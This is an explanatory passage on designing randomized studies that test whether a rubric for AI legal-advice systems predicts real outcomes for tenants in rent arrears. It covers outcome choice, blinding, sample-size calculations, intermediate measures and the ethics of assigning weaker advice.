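Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a rubric for housing advice measures something that helps tenants. They could recruit tenants in England who have rent arrears and a notice from their landlord, and give each tenant one of two versions of an AI system, both using the same model. One version would have extra instructions to ask about the notice and the condition of the property, which should raise its score.

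1. Choose outcomes that advice can affect and that arrive soon enough. Whether the tenant sends the court a defence by the deadline is a good choice. Whether she is happy a year later depends on too much else. The evaluator should also record whether she keeps her home, even if the study is too small to detect a difference.
2. Record the facts of the case at the start. The researchers need to know how much she owes, when the notice came and who her landlord is, so that they can compare like with like. But a tenant who has just answered a question about repairs is more likely to mention the leak to the AI system. It is safer to collect the notice and the rent statement first and ask about repairs after the conversation. The researchers should not pass these facts to the system.
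3. Grade the advice before anyone knows the outcomes. The graders should not know which version a tenant used, and the evaluator should lock the scores before the first follow-up call.
4. Assign tenants to the versions at random. Without this, a tenant who writes clearly may get a better answer and also cope better with the court, so scores would predict outcomes even if the advice made no difference. The same problem remains among tenants who use the same version, so the main test should be the comparison between versions.
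5. Follow up everyone, including people who abandoned the conversation. Agweyu and colleagues kept calling patients daily if they didn't answer, and lost only 90 of 9,702. Even so, there were only 196 treatment failures in the whole trial, so the missing patients could have affected the result if many of them had done badly. With tenants' consent, court records can fill some of the gaps.
6. Decide in advance what result would count against the rubric. The evaluator might say that a version scoring 10 points higher should lead at least 5% more of all tenants to file a defence on time. If half the tenants in each group file one and each group has 1,000 tenants, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points. That rules out the predicted benefit and counts against the rubric. With 100 tenants in each group, the interval would be about 14 points either way, so the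 same result would settle nothing.

Two versions of one system allow only one comparison. Tenants might do better with the higher-scoring version because it is friendlier or quicker to read, rather than because of anything in the rubric. Testing several versions that each add something different, such as questions about repairs or an explanation of the deadline, would help show which criteria matter.

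### How many clients the study needs

Random error weakens the observed correlation here, as it does with human advisers. With a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.6 for the score and 0.5 for the outcome, the expected observed correlation is

0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.27

The number of clients needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* is roughly

*n* = (2.8 ÷ *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)]

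If the true correlation is 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.27 and the study would need about 100 clients. But 0.5 may be optimistic. If the true correlation were 0.2, the observed correlation would be about 0.11 and the study would need about 650 clients.

The number also rises if all the systems give advice of similar quality. The real differences are then harder for graders to detect, so the score becomes less reliable. Luck and the client's circumstances also account for a larger share of the variation in outcomes, because quality varies less. The next table changes only how widely quality varies and keeps the effect of each extra point of quality constant.

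| Spread of true quality | Reliability of the score | Expected correlation | Clients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as wide | 0.86 | 0.56 | 23 |
| As in the example | 0.60 | 0.27 | About 100 |
| Half as wide | 0.27 | 0.10 | About 830 |
| A quarter as wide | 0.09 | 0.03 | About 10,000 |

A study of three leading systems with nearly equal scores could easily find no correlation between scores and client outcomes, even if the rubric is good. Including an older or simpler system makes the test much more powerful.

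These figures assume that the whole correlation comes from the advice. Comparing randomly assigned versions doesn't require that assumption, but the number of clients needed depends on the gap between the versions' average scores. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliabilities are the original ones, and the true correlation of 0.5 is entirely due to the advice. Each extra point of quality then improves the outcome by about 0.046 standard deviations. A 10-point gap requires about 150 clients in total, a 5-point gap about 600, and a 2-point gap about 3,800.

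### Measures that arrive before the outcome

Whether a client remembers the next step is one of the first things an evaluator can measure. The day after the conversation, a researcher asks the man with mortgage arrears what he plans to do next and by when. An adviser who has read his letter, but not the AI system's answer, decides whether the plan is sound. If the man says he will ring the card companies and doesn't mention 14 May, the advice has failed in an important way, even if it scored well.

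Later, the researcher can check whether the client filed the form, met the deadline and went to the hearing. A copy of the form or a court record is better evidence than the client's word. The researcher should measure whether the client took sound steps rather than whether he followed the advice, because otherwise a system that persuaded people to skip their hearings would score well.

Such measures depend more directly on the advice and less on luck, so a much smaller study can detect a difference. Suppose a better system raises the share of tenants who file a defence from 40% to 60%, and filing one raises the chance of keeping the home from 50% to 60%. The share who keep their homes then rises only from 54% to 56%. A study would need about 95 tenants in each group to detect the rise in defences, but about 9,700 to detect the rise in homes kept.

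The weakness of this approach is that it assumes filing a defence helps. Advisers' records or court data may support that assumption, but tenants with strong cases are probably more likely to file, which would exaggerate the benefit. A better result on an intermediate measure can even accompany worse care. In Korom and colleagues' study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines had sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. An evaluator who treated fewer visits elsewhere as a sign of good care would therefore have rated the inappropriate prescribing higher. Those patients may have been content because they got the medicine they wanted.

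Measuring several steps also helps explain a disappointing result. If tenants given higher-scoring advice can't remember the next step, the rubric probably needs stricter criteria on clarity. If they remember it but don't take it, they may need a reminder or help with the form. If they take it and still fare no better, the experts who wrote the rubric may be wrong about what works.

### Giving some people weaker advice

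A validation study needs to compare versions of an AI system whose advice differs in quality, but researchers can't knowingly give a tenant advice that could lead to her eviction. They should first test both versions on invented cases and exclude any version that fails on critical points. Consent alone isn't enough, because people in trouble may agree to anything that offers help.

Randomly assigning people to versions that pass is easier to defend if experts disagree about which version will help clients more. It is also easier to defend if the public already uses the weaker version, because participants then get nothing worse than they could have found themselves. The researchers should still tell participants that the versions differ and that the advice may be wrong, and should refer anyone with a hearing in the next few days straight to a human adviser.

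For everyone else, an adviser can read each conversation within a day or two and call the tenant if the advice has a dangerous omission. If the researcher has already asked the tenant what she plans to do next, the call won't affect that answer, but it will affect later measures by removing some of the difference between the versions. A study with this safeguard can test whether better advice improves a client's understanding, but it will understate how much bad advice harms people who have nobody to correct it.

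An independent committee should also be able to stop the study. The committee that oversaw the Penda trial reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend ending the trial. A housing study might need an earlier review, because a tenant who loses her home before the researchers discover which version was worse may not be able to get it back through the court.
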